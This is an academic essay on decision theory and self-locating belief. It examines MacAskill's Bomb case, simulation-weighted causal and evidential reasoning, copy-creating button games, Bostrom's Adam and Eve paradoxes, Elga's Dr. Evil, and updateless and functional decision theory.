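The large sum at stake in transparent Newcomb makes it easy to accept a small certain loss. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a case where the certain loss is large and the sum at stake is small. A person must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor is wrong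 once in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

MacAskill criticizes functional decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave that answer everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's simulation. It recommends Left, which MacAskill thinks is plainly wrong. He says that CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

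To apply the weights, suppose that the predictor, Omega, runs one simulation, in which the simulated person sees the same bomb and note. Omega stops the simulation as soon as she chooses, so she doesn't burn if she takes Left. She cares only about what happens to the original. Suppose also that burning to death is as bad for the original as losing $10 million, and that if she finds no bomb, she takes Left for free.

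Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs about $100. A policy of taking Left costs $10 million once in a trillion trillion times, an average of far less than a cent. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars.

With the bomb in view, the answer depends on what she expects to do:

| She expects to take | Chance that she is the original | Advantage of taking Left |
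|---|---|---|
| Left | About one in a trillion trillion | About $10,000,000 |
| Right | About 1/2 | About −$4,999,900 |

If she expects to take Left, Omega almost never plants a real bomb, so any bomb she sees is almost certainly simulated. She also expects the original to take Left even if there is a bomb. If she took Right now, Omega would plant a real bomb and the original would burn, so she has strong reason to take Left.

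If she expects to take Right, Omega nearly always plants a bomb, and both the original and the simulation see it. Taking Left would save the original $100 if she is the simulation, but kill her if she is the original. At even odds, the chance to save $100 isn't nearly worth the risk of death.

Both policies are therefore ratifiable. A third policy, taking Left slightly less than half the time, is also ratifiable, but it is the worst available and burns her in about a quarter of cases. Transparent Newcomb had only one ratifiable policy because the original gave up $1,000 for the sake of a million. Here the original would give up her life to save $100, which makes sense only if the person choosing is almost sure she isn't the original, and she can be that sure only if she already expects to take Left.

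An evidential halfer takes Left and doesn't face this split. She assumes that both copies choose alike, so she compares a negligible average loss with a loss of $100. As in counterfactual mugging, adding a simulation reverses the evidential agent's choice, because she can no longer be certain that the bomb is real.

One comment on MacAskill's critique suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, arguing that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities of horrible outcomes. The fine makes Left easier to accept, but the split remains. Someone who expects to take Right still loses $400 on average by switching to Left. Left becomes the only ratifiable policy when the fine is below about $200.

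### Should she take a bomb that she can see?

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a person is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes the same objection. The person knows the bomb is in the box, and taking Left will benefit nobody. Taking Left and burning to death isn't sensible just because such situations are extremely rare.

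Some defenders of Left reply that the agent is being judged at the wrong moment. They argue that a policy of taking Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one in its favour, so complaining about the bomb is like complaining about an excellent bet that happened to lose. This defence does not involve simulations. MacAskill can accept much of it, since he distinguishes the right sort of person to be from the right act to perform.

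Another comment on his critique makes the argument relevant to simulation-weighting, which is that if the predictor simulated her reading the note, she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. But the table shows that she is almost certainly the simulation only if she expects to take Left. If she expects to take Right, she has about an even chance of being the original, so she can't use this argument to persuade herself to take the bomb. The argument shows that a person who takes Left can have consistent beliefs, but not that everyone who sees the bomb should take it.

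The reply also depends on the simulation seeing a bomb. If Omega shows the simulation an empty Left box, she will take it because it is free. Anyone who sees a bomb is then the original, facing one of Omega's rare mistakes, and should pay the $100 to take Right. Taking Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb is also the best policy to adopt in advance, so in this version the agent has no reason to abandon that policy after seeing the bomb.

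As in Newcomb's problem, a completely selfish person can ignore the possibility that she is the simulation, so she should take Right. Someone who expects to take Left needs to value the original's money at only about a trillion-trillionth of her own for that conclusion to change, but no ordinary amount of concern for the original is enough for someone who expects to take Right.

An actual person in this situation would have a better reason to take Right. As another commenter points out, she is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have met its one mistake in a trillion trillion. If burning is valued at $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the chance that nobody simulated her and somebody just planted a bomb is below 1 in 100,000. She therefore has to be 99.999 percent sure that she was simulated to take Left, whereas a slight suspicion that Omega had simulated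 her was enough reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Checking whether her policy is ratifiable won't protect her from this mistake. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that somebody simply planted the bomb. A policy of taking Left then costs her an average of $4 million. But if she expects to follow that policy, she still calculates that Left is about $2 million better than Right, because she has a 60 percent chance of being the simulation and believes the original, on seeing a bomb, will take it. To avoid burning, she has to compare whole policies, as the causal thirder did when Omega required two simulations to pay.

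### Cases with a clearer verdict

Several of MacAskill's critics reject Guaranteed Payoffs because of a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she gets there. When she arrives, she is safe whether or not she pays, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the money. If the driver can foresee this, he leaves her to die.

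If the driver predicts by simulating the hitchhiker's arrival in the city, the case works like transparent Newcomb. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and her life is worth far more than $1,000, so paying is the only ratifiable policy. If he predicts by reading her face, she can't be a simulation, so a causal reasoner in her position keeps the money.

In a more gruesome case from the 2026 essay, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and simulates a person to find out whether she will painfully cut off her own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9 percent of the time, and wakes her only if it predicts that she will do it. The essay uses the case against functional decision theory, but it is also harder for simulation-weighting than Bomb. If the thirty years have passed and she intends to keep her leg, the original would be awake only if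 the predictor had made a mistake, so thirding makes her about 99.9 percent sure that she is the simulation. If waking up is more than about twice as good as losing a leg is bad, cutting off the leg is the only ratifiable policy.

In Bomb, a causal thirder can stick with Right if she expects to choose it, but here she has no such option. Anyone who thinks a person who has been awake for thirty years should obviously keep her leg has to reject the weights, deny that the simulation would care about the original, or deny that a simulation could include thirty years of convincing memories.

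### Stipulating that she isn't the simulation

MacAskill can also reply that his problem rules out doubt about the bomb, because he stipulates that the agent is certain what each act would cause. But if the simulation sees the same bomb and reads the same note, it is just as certain and is wrong, because its bomb isn't real and its note reports a prediction that Omega hasn't made yet. For the original's certainty to be justified, she needs some evidence that the simulation lacks.

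If the problem is changed so that she has that evidence, or so that Omega predicts her choice without a simulation, her credence in being the simulation is zero. Taking Left would kill her and benefit nobody, so a causal or evidential reasoner takes Right however she weights copies. The commenter who offered the simulation reply accepts this, and compares her to someone who wakes up partway through the hitchhiker's journey, after the driver has decided to save her.

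With this stipulation, simulation-weighting respects Guaranteed Payoffs but can fail to recommend the policy that is best in advance. If Omega's prediction depends on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, people who would take Left do better on average. Functional decision theory may still recommend Left for that reason, but an agent who knows she isn't the simulation can't reach the same answer from uncertainty about which copy she is.

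Cooper and colleagues avoid this limit by using a generous test for copies, under which a copy needn't share the agent's observations. They defend the test with the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. If each twin looks at her feet and concludes that she can't be the other, causal reasoning leads her to betray her sister, however alike they are.

In Bomb, their test would allow a person to think that she might be Omega's prediction even if Omega never simulated anyone looking at a bomb. Left could then be ratifiable again. But the simulation argument was plausible because her uncertainty came from being unable to tell two situations apart, and here it would not. She would have to doubt that she was the person standing in front of the boxes while knowing that nobody else had ever seen them.

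## Actions and threats that change the number of copies

In most cases so far, every copy wanted money for the original, and Omega decided how many copies to make. The advice gets stranger when a person's own choice creates the copies and each copy cares only about herself.

### A button that creates copies

A short forum post, *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, describes a person at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates 1,000 copies of her, each facing what looks like the same computer and buttons. A copy's buttons create no further copies. None of them knows whether she is the original, and each cares only about her own payoff.

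| | Payoff for "sim" | Payoff for "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"Sim" pays 0.1 more whoever she is, so a causal reasoner presses it whatever weights she uses.

An evidential reasoner assumes that everyone at a button chooses alike. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets 0.9. If she presses "sim", there are 1,001 people at buttons and only one is the original, so her expected payoff is

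1/1001 × 1 + 1000/1001 × 0.2 = 201/1001, or about 0.20.

She therefore presses "not sim", although "sim" would have paid her more. Evidential halfing avoided the problems in the $101 game and the absent-minded driver case, but it doesn't help here, because only one possible world is left once she supposes that everyone presses "sim". Under either halfing or thirding, she then divides her credence equally among the 1,001 people in that world.

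In another variant in the post, the computer runs the simulations a year later. The copies would then be wrong about the date, and the evidential reasoner who presses "not sim" would seem to choose which year it is.

One commenter objects that pressing "sim" makes nothing worse for the person who presses it and only makes her less sure who she is. The commenter compares this to erasing the best evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making one less likely. Another commenter points out that the argument for "sim" has the same form as the argument for two-boxing. Taking both boxes is also better whatever the facts are, but one-boxers don't consider that a sufficient reason to do it.

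That is a fair reply to someone who one-boxes for purely evidential reasons, but a causal thirder can consistently one-box and press "sim". She one-boxes because her choice might cause Omega to put in the million, but nothing she does at the buttons could cause her to be the original. The comparison with Newcomb's problem is also imperfect because one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, while originals who press "not sim" leave with 0.9, less than the 1 they would get by pressing "sim". Pressing "sim" lowers the average payoff only by adding 1,000 people who would not otherwise have existed.

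Some people have considered the same choice on a much larger scale. *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, another forum post, argues that we should become more confident that we live in a simulation if humanity is moving towards making simulations, and less confident if it is moving away. A commenter on the button game wonders whether we should therefore commit to simulating our ancestors and giving them a pleasant afterlife, since this might make it more likely that we will have one too. The global-warming objection applies here too, and another commenter adds that it would be cruel to recreate all the suffering in our world just to make the simulations convincing.

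In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that we are probably in a simulation but denies that running simulations ourselves must raise the odds. The button game shows how someone could run simulations without raising the odds that she is in one. The copies' computers create nobody, so a person who pressed "sim" and then watched 1,000 copies appear would know that she was the original.

### What a selfish copy wants

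Several commenters doubt that identical copies can have different goals. Armstrong answers this kind of doubt with the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They hold the same belief in the same words but want different things. The forum post's author similarly restated the game in money, with each player wanting as much as possible in her own hand at the end.

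Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish person identifies with one body and gets nothing from a world where that body doesn't exist. A psychologically selfish person doesn't care which body she has. If only one copy exists, she counts that copy as herself, but if two exist, she cares about only one of them.

He applies this to the coupon that pays £1 on tails, in a version of Sleeping Beauty where experimenters create one person on heads and two on tails. For someone who is physically selfish, buying at a price of x pounds is worth

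½(1 − x) − ¼x,

because half of the time that the coin lands heads, the experimenters create the other body and she loses nothing. She will pay up to 67 pence, as a thirder would. Someone who is psychologically selfish will pay no more than 50 pence, like a Beauty who cares about the average her copies make.

The same distinction divides people over the buttons. A physically selfish person presses "sim", because it gives her 1 instead of 0.9 if she is the original, and 0.2 instead of no existence at all if she is a copy. A psychologically selfish person who expects everyone to choose alike presses "not sim", because she would rather be the only player and get 0.9 than be one of 1,001 players who get 0.20 on average. The commenter who brought up global warming makes much the same distinction, saying that the objection is meant for people who think physical continuity makes them who they are,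 and that someone who cares about psychological continuity instead has a good reason not to press "sim". So part of the disagreement over the buttons is about personal identity, and no choice of weights will settle that part.

### When the copies prefer the other button

Commenters on the post noticed that the game would be harder if the copies did better by pressing "not sim". Suppose a copy gets 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim", while the original's payoffs stay the same. A person who expects to press "sim" is probably a copy and should therefore press "not sim", but if she expects to press "not sim", she is probably the original and should press "sim".

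Let p be the probability that each player presses "sim". There is one original and an expected 1,000p copies, so for a causal thirder the advantage of pressing "sim" is

(0.1 − 1,000p × 0.1) ÷ (1 + 1,000p).

This is positive when p is below 1/1000 and negative when p is above it. Pressing "sim" with probability 1/1000 is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and someone who follows it thinks she is equally likely to be the original or a copy.

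A causal halfer instead settles on a probability of about 0.5005 of pressing "sim". She gives the world with 1,001 players no extra weight for having more players, so her credence that she is a copy reaches 50% only when the original is about 50% likely to press "sim". Evidential reasoners of both kinds still never press it.

Cooper and colleagues' theorem, which says that a causal thirder can always ratify the best policy in advance, is no help in choosing between these answers. It assumes that all the copies are trying to increase one shared payoff. Here each has her own, so "the best policy" could mean several things:

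| What the policy is supposed to maximise | Best probability of pressing "sim" | Expected result of the best policy | Expected result at p = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's payoff | 1 | 1 | 0.9001 |
| Everyone's payoffs added together | 1 | 101 | 1.1 |
| The average payoff per player | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8993 |

The causal thirder's policy isn't the best by any of these measures, but this is no more surprising than two selfish prisoners betraying each other. If all the players cared about the total, the theorem would apply again, and a causal thirder would always press "sim".

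### Adam and Eve

In the button game, pressing "sim" makes a person think that she is probably a copy. If she already knows who she is, halfing instead makes the creation of the copies seem unlikely.

Suppose that pressing "sim" creates the 1,000 copies only if a fair coin, tossed afterwards, lands heads. She presses it, and the computer truthfully tells her that she is the original. A halfer now gives heads a probability of only 1/1002, even though in this case the coin hasn't been tossed yet. Her reasoning is the same as when learning that it was the first waking made her almost sure that there wouldn't be a million wakings.

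Bostrom tells several stories with this structure in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The self-sampling assumption, which is halfing with a very large reference class, says that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who will ever exist.

Adam and Eve know that they are the first two people, and that if Eve has a child, they will be expelled from Eden and have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve conceives, they will be the first two of more than two billion people, which is a very unlikely position to be in, whereas if she doesn't, they are the only people who will ever live. The self-sampling assumption tells them to reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives. Starting from an even chance of pregnancy, this reduces the risk to less than one in a billion.

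In another story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a certain way to conceive, and they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily, the chance of this is one in 10,000. But because having a child would lead to two billion people, Adam can be about 99.999 percent sure that a wounded deer will appear, so he rests and waits. The couple can apparently even affect the past. If they resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a deck that Adam shuffled earlier, they should expect to find it there.

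Bostrom argues that these stories don't show that Adam has magical powers. Adam's resolution indicates that a deer will come, as a falling barometer indicates rain, but doesn't cause it to come. We can be confident that no deer would have appeared if Adam had really tried this, because we know that billions of people came after him. Adam doesn't know that, so he can't reach the same conclusion. Bostrom thinks Adam's expectation of a deer would be reasonable but wrong. He says that any rule for reasoning under uncertainty misleads some people, and that the first two humans are in an extremely unusual position.

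This defence is more convincing about the magic than about the belief. Bostrom still calls the advice to Eve deeply counterintuitive and then looks for a theory that lets the reference class vary.

Causal decision theory only partly removes the problem. It gives Adam no reason to make his resolution in order to get a deer, since the resolution wouldn't cause one to appear. But suppose the state of Eve's body already settles whether she would conceive. If she is a causal halfer who expects to abstain, she will have no descendants whatever the state of her body, so she puts the risk at one half and has a good reason to abstain. If she expects to give in, she puts the risk at less than one in a billion and has no reason to abstain. Both policies are ratifiable, as they were for the person who saw the bomb.

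Bostrom describes a similar case, set in 2100, in which a world government faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. The government resolves that after any burst it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live. A non-causal theory recommends this plan because adopting it is evidence that the bursts won't happen. A causal theory rejects the plan on most views of causation. But if a long enough run of coincidences would count as causation, Bostrom thinks the government should do whatever it first guesses it will do.

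Thirding avoids these results. It initially makes a world with billions of people far more probable, but learning that one is among the first two people exactly cancels that increase, so Eve's risk of pregnancy stays at one half and the deer's chance at one in 10,000. According to the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, a collection of papers on the subject, Ken Olum took this approach in 2002 and accepted the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion as a consequence. That seems a reasonable trade for someone whose choices can create people, because the Presumptuous Philosopher is overconfident about cosmology, whereas a halfer in Eve's position would be overconfident about the results of her own actions.

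### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Other people may also create copies to put pressure on someone. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation, where it is having exactly his experiences, including reading this message. The PDF will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and torture it otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never misleads anyone.

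Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he does care about himself, and he might be the duplicate. Let T be how bad torture would be for him, V how much he values the success of his plan, and d his credence that he is the duplicate. Surrendering is better if

d × T > (1 − d) × V.

Causal and evidential reasoners agree about this, because what happens to each reader depends only on what that reader does. Thirders and halfers agree too, because they know from the message exactly how many duplicates there are. The remaining question is how large d should be.

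Elga's answer is one half. More generally, he argues that if a person knows that several people in her world are in a state that feels just like hers, she should give equal credence to being each of them. He starts with a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

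1. The probability of heads is 10 percent.
2. If Al learned that he was Al, it would still be 10 percent.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it would still be 10 percent.

The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al", and the third implies the same of "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, at 45 percent each, and the two heads possibilities get 5 percent each. So Al should be 50 percent confident that he is Al.

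Only the third claim is controversial. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up has exactly the information in the third claim. Elga says that this person has learned nothing about the coin, since someone would have woken up feeling just like this either way. If he should instead trust his memories of being Al, he should be sure that the coin landed heads. Al could then predict the night before that whoever woke up would say "I made it!" with complete confidence, even though there is a 90 percent chance that it would be the duplicate.

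Critics answer that this is circular. If Al were 90 percent confident of being Al in the original story, the information in the third claim would raise his probability of heads to 50 percent. The information makes no difference only to someone who already divides his credence equally. So Elga's story doesn't prove his principle to someone who rejects it, but that person must accept that anyone who wakes from this experiment should be much more confident of heads than the coin warrants.

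Dr. Evil may object that he remembers growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga replies that Dr. Evil can trust these memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life without trusting that he is the one who lived it. Similarly, someone who had received another person's childhood memories in a transplant could remember a one-eyed teddy bear and be sure that some child had held it, while also being sure that she hadn't.

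Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to the principle itself. He thinks that it confuses risk, where a person has definite probabilities, with uncertainty, where she doesn't, and that principles like it tend to lead to incoherence in paradoxical cases. In his view, we start with uncertainty, and a person needs a justification for treating something as a risk. If he is right, Dr. Evil has no particular value of d to use. That removes Elga's argument for surrendering, but Dr. Evil still can't say that d is small. If torture would be 99 times as bad for him as the failure of his plan, surrendering is better whenever d is above 1 percent.

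### More duplicates

The PDF can increase the pressure by making more duplicates. If there are n of them and Dr. Evil divides his credence equally, his chance of being a duplicate is n/(n + 1), and he should surrender if

n × T > V.

A fanatic who values his plan 500 times as much as avoiding torture would hold out if there were 499 duplicates of him and give in if there were 501. Elga recalls a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is called "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Elga thinks that if there are enough such brains, the man should be confident that he is one of them.

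This assumes that the message is true. If Dr. Evil is a thirder, a large enough number of claimed duplicates can outweigh his doubts, as it did when Omega had a tiny chance of running a trillion simulations. A one-in-a-million chance that the PDF has made a billion duplicates is enough to make him 99.9 percent sure that he is one of them, while a halfer's credence stays just below one in a million. The PDF could therefore frighten a thirder by naming a larger number, unless his doubts grew as fast as the number did. Elga's principle doesn't settle whether the thirder or the halfer is right, because it applies only to people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to give equal credence to *every* situation that would feel the same, since each of us would then have to think it as likely as not that we are a brain in a vat.

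The rule that protects Eve from the serpent also makes Dr. Evil vulnerable to bluffs. A halfer has the opposite problem, and can reason himself into doubting that the people he is about to create will exist.

### Refusing as a policy

Dr. Evil might deter such threats by being the sort of person who never gives in to them, but only if the PDF's decision depends on what it expects him to do. Suppose it makes a duplicate only if it predicts that he will surrender, and its predictions are right 99 percent of the time.

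Before any message arrives, Dr. Evil is sure who he is, and refusing looks like an excellent policy. The PDF will rarely threaten him, and if it does so by mistake, he can carry on with his plan while the duplicate suffers. Even if he counted the duplicate's torture as his own, refusing would be worth V − 0.01T on average and surrendering 0.01V, so refusing would be better unless torture were more than 99 times as bad as failure.

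By the time Dr. Evil reads the message, the duplicate exists, whatever the PDF predicted he would do, and he has an even chance of being that duplicate. If torture is worse than failure, he now does better to surrender, and a PDF that can foresee this will threaten him. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay a gang may suffer for it, but he also benefits from his reputation for refusing. The duplicate gets no such benefit, because he wouldn't exist if a reputation for refusing had deterred the PDF.

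Having the PDF make its prediction by simulating Dr. Evil as he reads the message would help, but only if the copies care about one another. Suppose the PDF follows the simulation 98 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. A reader who expects to refuse is then about 98 percent sure that he is the simulation. If he cares about duplicates, he has a strong reason to refuse, because surrendering would probably lead the PDF to make a duplicate, who would refuse and suffer for it. If he is completely selfish and the PDF does nothing to the simulation either way, he can ignore the possibility that he is the simulation, as a selfish person could in Newcomb's problem. The remaining 2 percent is split equally between being Dr. Evil and being the duplicate, so he surrenders.

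Elga describes a way for a selfish Dr. Evil to still have a reason to refuse to surrender after he has read the message. He could fill his battlestation in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences, and arrange to torture any that surrender. When the message comes, he is far more likely to be one of these brains than the PDF's duplicate, so he should refuse. One brain for each of the PDF's duplicates would be enough, because his risk of torture would then be the same whether or not he surrendered, and only the value of his plan would be left to consider. But the PDF could have made thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could have made millions of brains. Elga says he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race". Dr. Evil would also have to finish building the brains before the message arrived, because afterwards he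 couldn't be sure that he was building anything outside the PDF's laboratory.

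## Whether the weights are fitted to the answer wanted

Dr. Evil builds brains in vats to give himself a reason to refuse. A sceptic might suspect that people who weight their choices by simulations also give themselves a reason for the choice they want, just by choosing convenient weights. Omega doesn't usually reveal how many copies it runs, so the agent has to estimate how likely she is to be one of them. If she can pick any estimate, she can pick one that supports whichever choice pays best.

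Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. If q is the agent's credence that she is the simulation, one-boxing is better by q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $400,000, which is positive when q is above 2/7. Someone who has worked out that one-boxers end up richer can set q to 1/2, and someone who has worked out that two-boxers do can set it to 1/10. A credence chosen this way doesn't explain the choice, and they might as well say that they are following the most profitable policy.

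This objection combines three charges:

- The credence is adjustable, because nothing fixes its value.
- The agent derives it from the result she wants.
- It is redundant, because even an honest credence only leads her to a policy she could have worked out directly.

### How far the credence can be adjusted

If Omega runs simulations, the number of copies is a fact, though the agent may not know it. The weights are less constrained when Omega simulates nobody and the agent treats its prediction as one of the things she might be. Cooper and colleagues give a general rule for setting the weights in this case, based on how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in her probability of choosing each act.

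If Omega is right 75 percent of the time and the agent one-boxes with probability p, Omega fills the opaque box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so each percentage point she adds to p adds half a point to her chance of the million. She can account for this by giving the prediction half the weight of an ordinary decision point and supposing that, if she is the prediction, her choice settles whether Omega fills the box. She can also give the prediction full weight and suppose that, if she is the prediction, her choice moves the chance of a full box by only 50 percentage points. The rule permits any weight r of 0.5 or more, provided she assumes that her choice as the prediction moves that chance by 0.5/r.

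| Weight of the prediction | Credence in being the prediction | Effect of her choice if she is | Advantage of one-boxing, $400,000 visible | Advantage of one-boxing, $600,000 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 100 points | $66,667 | −$66,667 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50 points | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 25 points | $33,333 | −$33,333 |
| 99 | 99/100 | about 0.5 points | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

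Her credence can be anywhere from one third to almost 1, but she can't get the answer she wants by choosing a value in that range. Every permitted credence favours one-boxing when $400,000 is visible and two-boxing when $600,000 is. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if the prediction responds smoothly to her probabilities, all the permitted weights make the same policies ratifiable.

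So the first charge is right that the number can be adjusted, but wrong that the choice depends on it. This defence is incomplete, because if a person may equally well be 33 or 99 percent sure that she is the prediction, it's hard to see what she believes about where she is. The number looks more like a choice of units than a belief. But when there are real simulations to count, thirding gives a definite answer.

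### Where the credence comes from

Cooper and colleagues define a theory of self-locating belief so that it can't depend on the payoffs. The table follows this rule. Changing the visible prize changes the advantage in each row but not the credence. Someone who announces a credence of 1/2 when one-boxing is profitable and 1/10 when it isn't breaks this rule.

Their method obeys this rule, and it sometimes fails. They prove that in some problems the best policy isn't ratifiable under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. A theory counts as reasonable here if it assigns some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, assigns none to situations that can't occur, and lets a copy's choice affect what that copy does.

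These failures require a predictor whose response jumps. Suppose Omega can read the agent's probability of one-boxing, and predicts one-boxing only if she is certain to do it. Omega checks twice, and fills the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing either time. If the transparent box holds $1,000, always one-boxing earns $1,000,000, and no other policy earns more than $1,000 on average.

Now suppose she expects to one-box and considers taking both boxes. If she is one of the checks, this does no harm, because the other check will still get the box filled. If she is the original, taking both gains her $1,000. Any credence in being the original therefore gives her a reason to take both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. This means she can't always justify the choice that pays best.

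Still, someone can choose a general rule for its results, even if the rule ignores the payoffs in each problem. Cooper and colleagues do this openly, saying they want beliefs that "*justify* good policies". They consider a different treatment for predictors that can read an agent's probabilities from her source code, and reject it partly because it doesn't support the best policy. They also adopt their generous test for copies partly because causal reasoning could otherwise miss the best policy.

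The size of this concession depends on whether Omega runs simulations. If it does, their rule gives the same choices as thirding, which has independent support from the Monday argument and the story of the Prince, neither of which has anything to do with making money from Omega. If it doesn't, the rule's main independent support is the idea that anything that behaves as the agent does might be the agent, and this idea has trouble with genes and church membership lists. In those cases the second charge seems to me largely right.

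Neal, by contrast, first asks how Omega could make its predictions and then accepts whatever choice follows. His detailed cases are partly an answer to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged others to describe a Newcomb problem fully and explain why a rational person in it would have the probabilities the problem requires. In the town of Norwegians and Italians, one-boxers end up $599,000 richer on average, yet Neal recommends taking both boxes because Omega simulates nobody. Someone who was fitting beliefs to payoffs would not accept that result, though Neal's beliefs could still be mistaken.

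### What the weights add to the best policy

The weighting is almost redundant as a way of calculating the best policy. To use the general rule, the agent has to know how the prediction varies with her own probabilities. If she knows that and the payoffs, she can work out the best policy without the weighting.

Under the general rule, as Cooper and colleagues prove, the weighted advantage of an act is proportional to the rate at which the average payoff rises as the policy shifts towards that act. A policy is ratifiable when this rate is zero or negative at the start of every possible shift. Ground that doesn't slope upwards in any direction may be a summit, but it may also be the top of a lower hill or the flat bottom of a valley. This is why the worst policy in the twins' prisoner's dilemma was ratifiable along with the best.

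The weights add a reason to act on the policy now. In counterfactual mugging, telling a causal decision theorist to follow the best policy only repeats the claim she rejects. But if she might be Omega's simulation, her payment might cause Omega to reward the original, which is the kind of reason she already accepts.

This defence works only if she really might be a simulation. If Omega simulates nobody, the general rule takes its weights from the same dependence that determines which policy is best. A causal theorist who doubted that this dependence mattered has no new reason to care about it when it is rewritten as a credence.

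### One output for every instance

Other theories don't count copies. In updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, the agent makes a single choice that applies everywhere her computation runs, so she doesn't need a credence about whether she is the simulation or the original.

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, argues against counting copies in one of the old mailing-list messages he collected in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded a person's mind to a computer and will support her family if she wins a game. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and asks her whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of her before she answers. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

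On average, 91 percent of the copies who hear the question are in a world where the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that gets the family supported nine times out of ten. The family gains no more when 91 copies guess correctly than when one does.

The example defeats evidential thirding, which favours "yes", but not every way of weighting copies. An evidential halfer keeps the probability of 0 at one tenth and answers "no". A causal thirder needs to know how the scientist gets one answer from 91 copies. If he picks one copy at random and reads its answer, the chance that her own answer wins the family's support is 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no", so she also answers "no".

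In the first of several versions of Dai's theory, the agent chooses the best output for the input she has received. In a later version, she chooses a plan that assigns an output to every possible input. Dai motivates the change with an example in which Omega numbers two copies 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Copy 1 can't tell whether A is better without knowing what copy 2 will do, but if both follow the plan "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", they will choose differently. Causal agents who test one response at a time face the same difficulty when Omega shows a full box to one simulation and an empty box to another.

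Dai also describes problems in which computing time matters as well as the agent's output. In one, two updateless agents play a single prisoner's dilemma, and one has vastly more time to think. While working out the consequences of her options, the agent with more time is likely to simulate the other, discover what she does, and betray her. In another problem, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The original has 10^200 steps, and an agent who uses too many of them loses the million even if she eventually one-boxes. Dai proposes that the agent choose which program to turn herself into and how long to spend deciding, but he says he isn't very happy with this solution.

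In that second problem, someone who thinks she might be the simulation has an ordinary reason to hurry, since she may have only 10^100 steps, but she still has to notice this in time.

### Supposing that a computation had a different output

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory. Schwarz refereed their paper and recommended major revisions, and he later published an edited version of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). As he explains the theory, the agent asks what would happen if functional decision theory gave "one box" as its output for the problem she faces, rather than what would happen if she took one box.

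That output is a mathematical fact. If the theory gives "one box", supposing that it gives "two boxes" is like supposing that 7 is an even number. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians reason from a false supposition, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the theory recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason from such suppositions, and treat this as the main open question for their theory.

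He suggests that the agent could instead suppose she is the kind of person who takes two boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. But the essay *Functional Decision Theory* argues that if she then uses her ordinary conditional credences, she ends up with an updateless form of evidential decision theory. She would then have to give up the harmless habit that accompanies an inherited illness, a result the theory was supposed to avoid.

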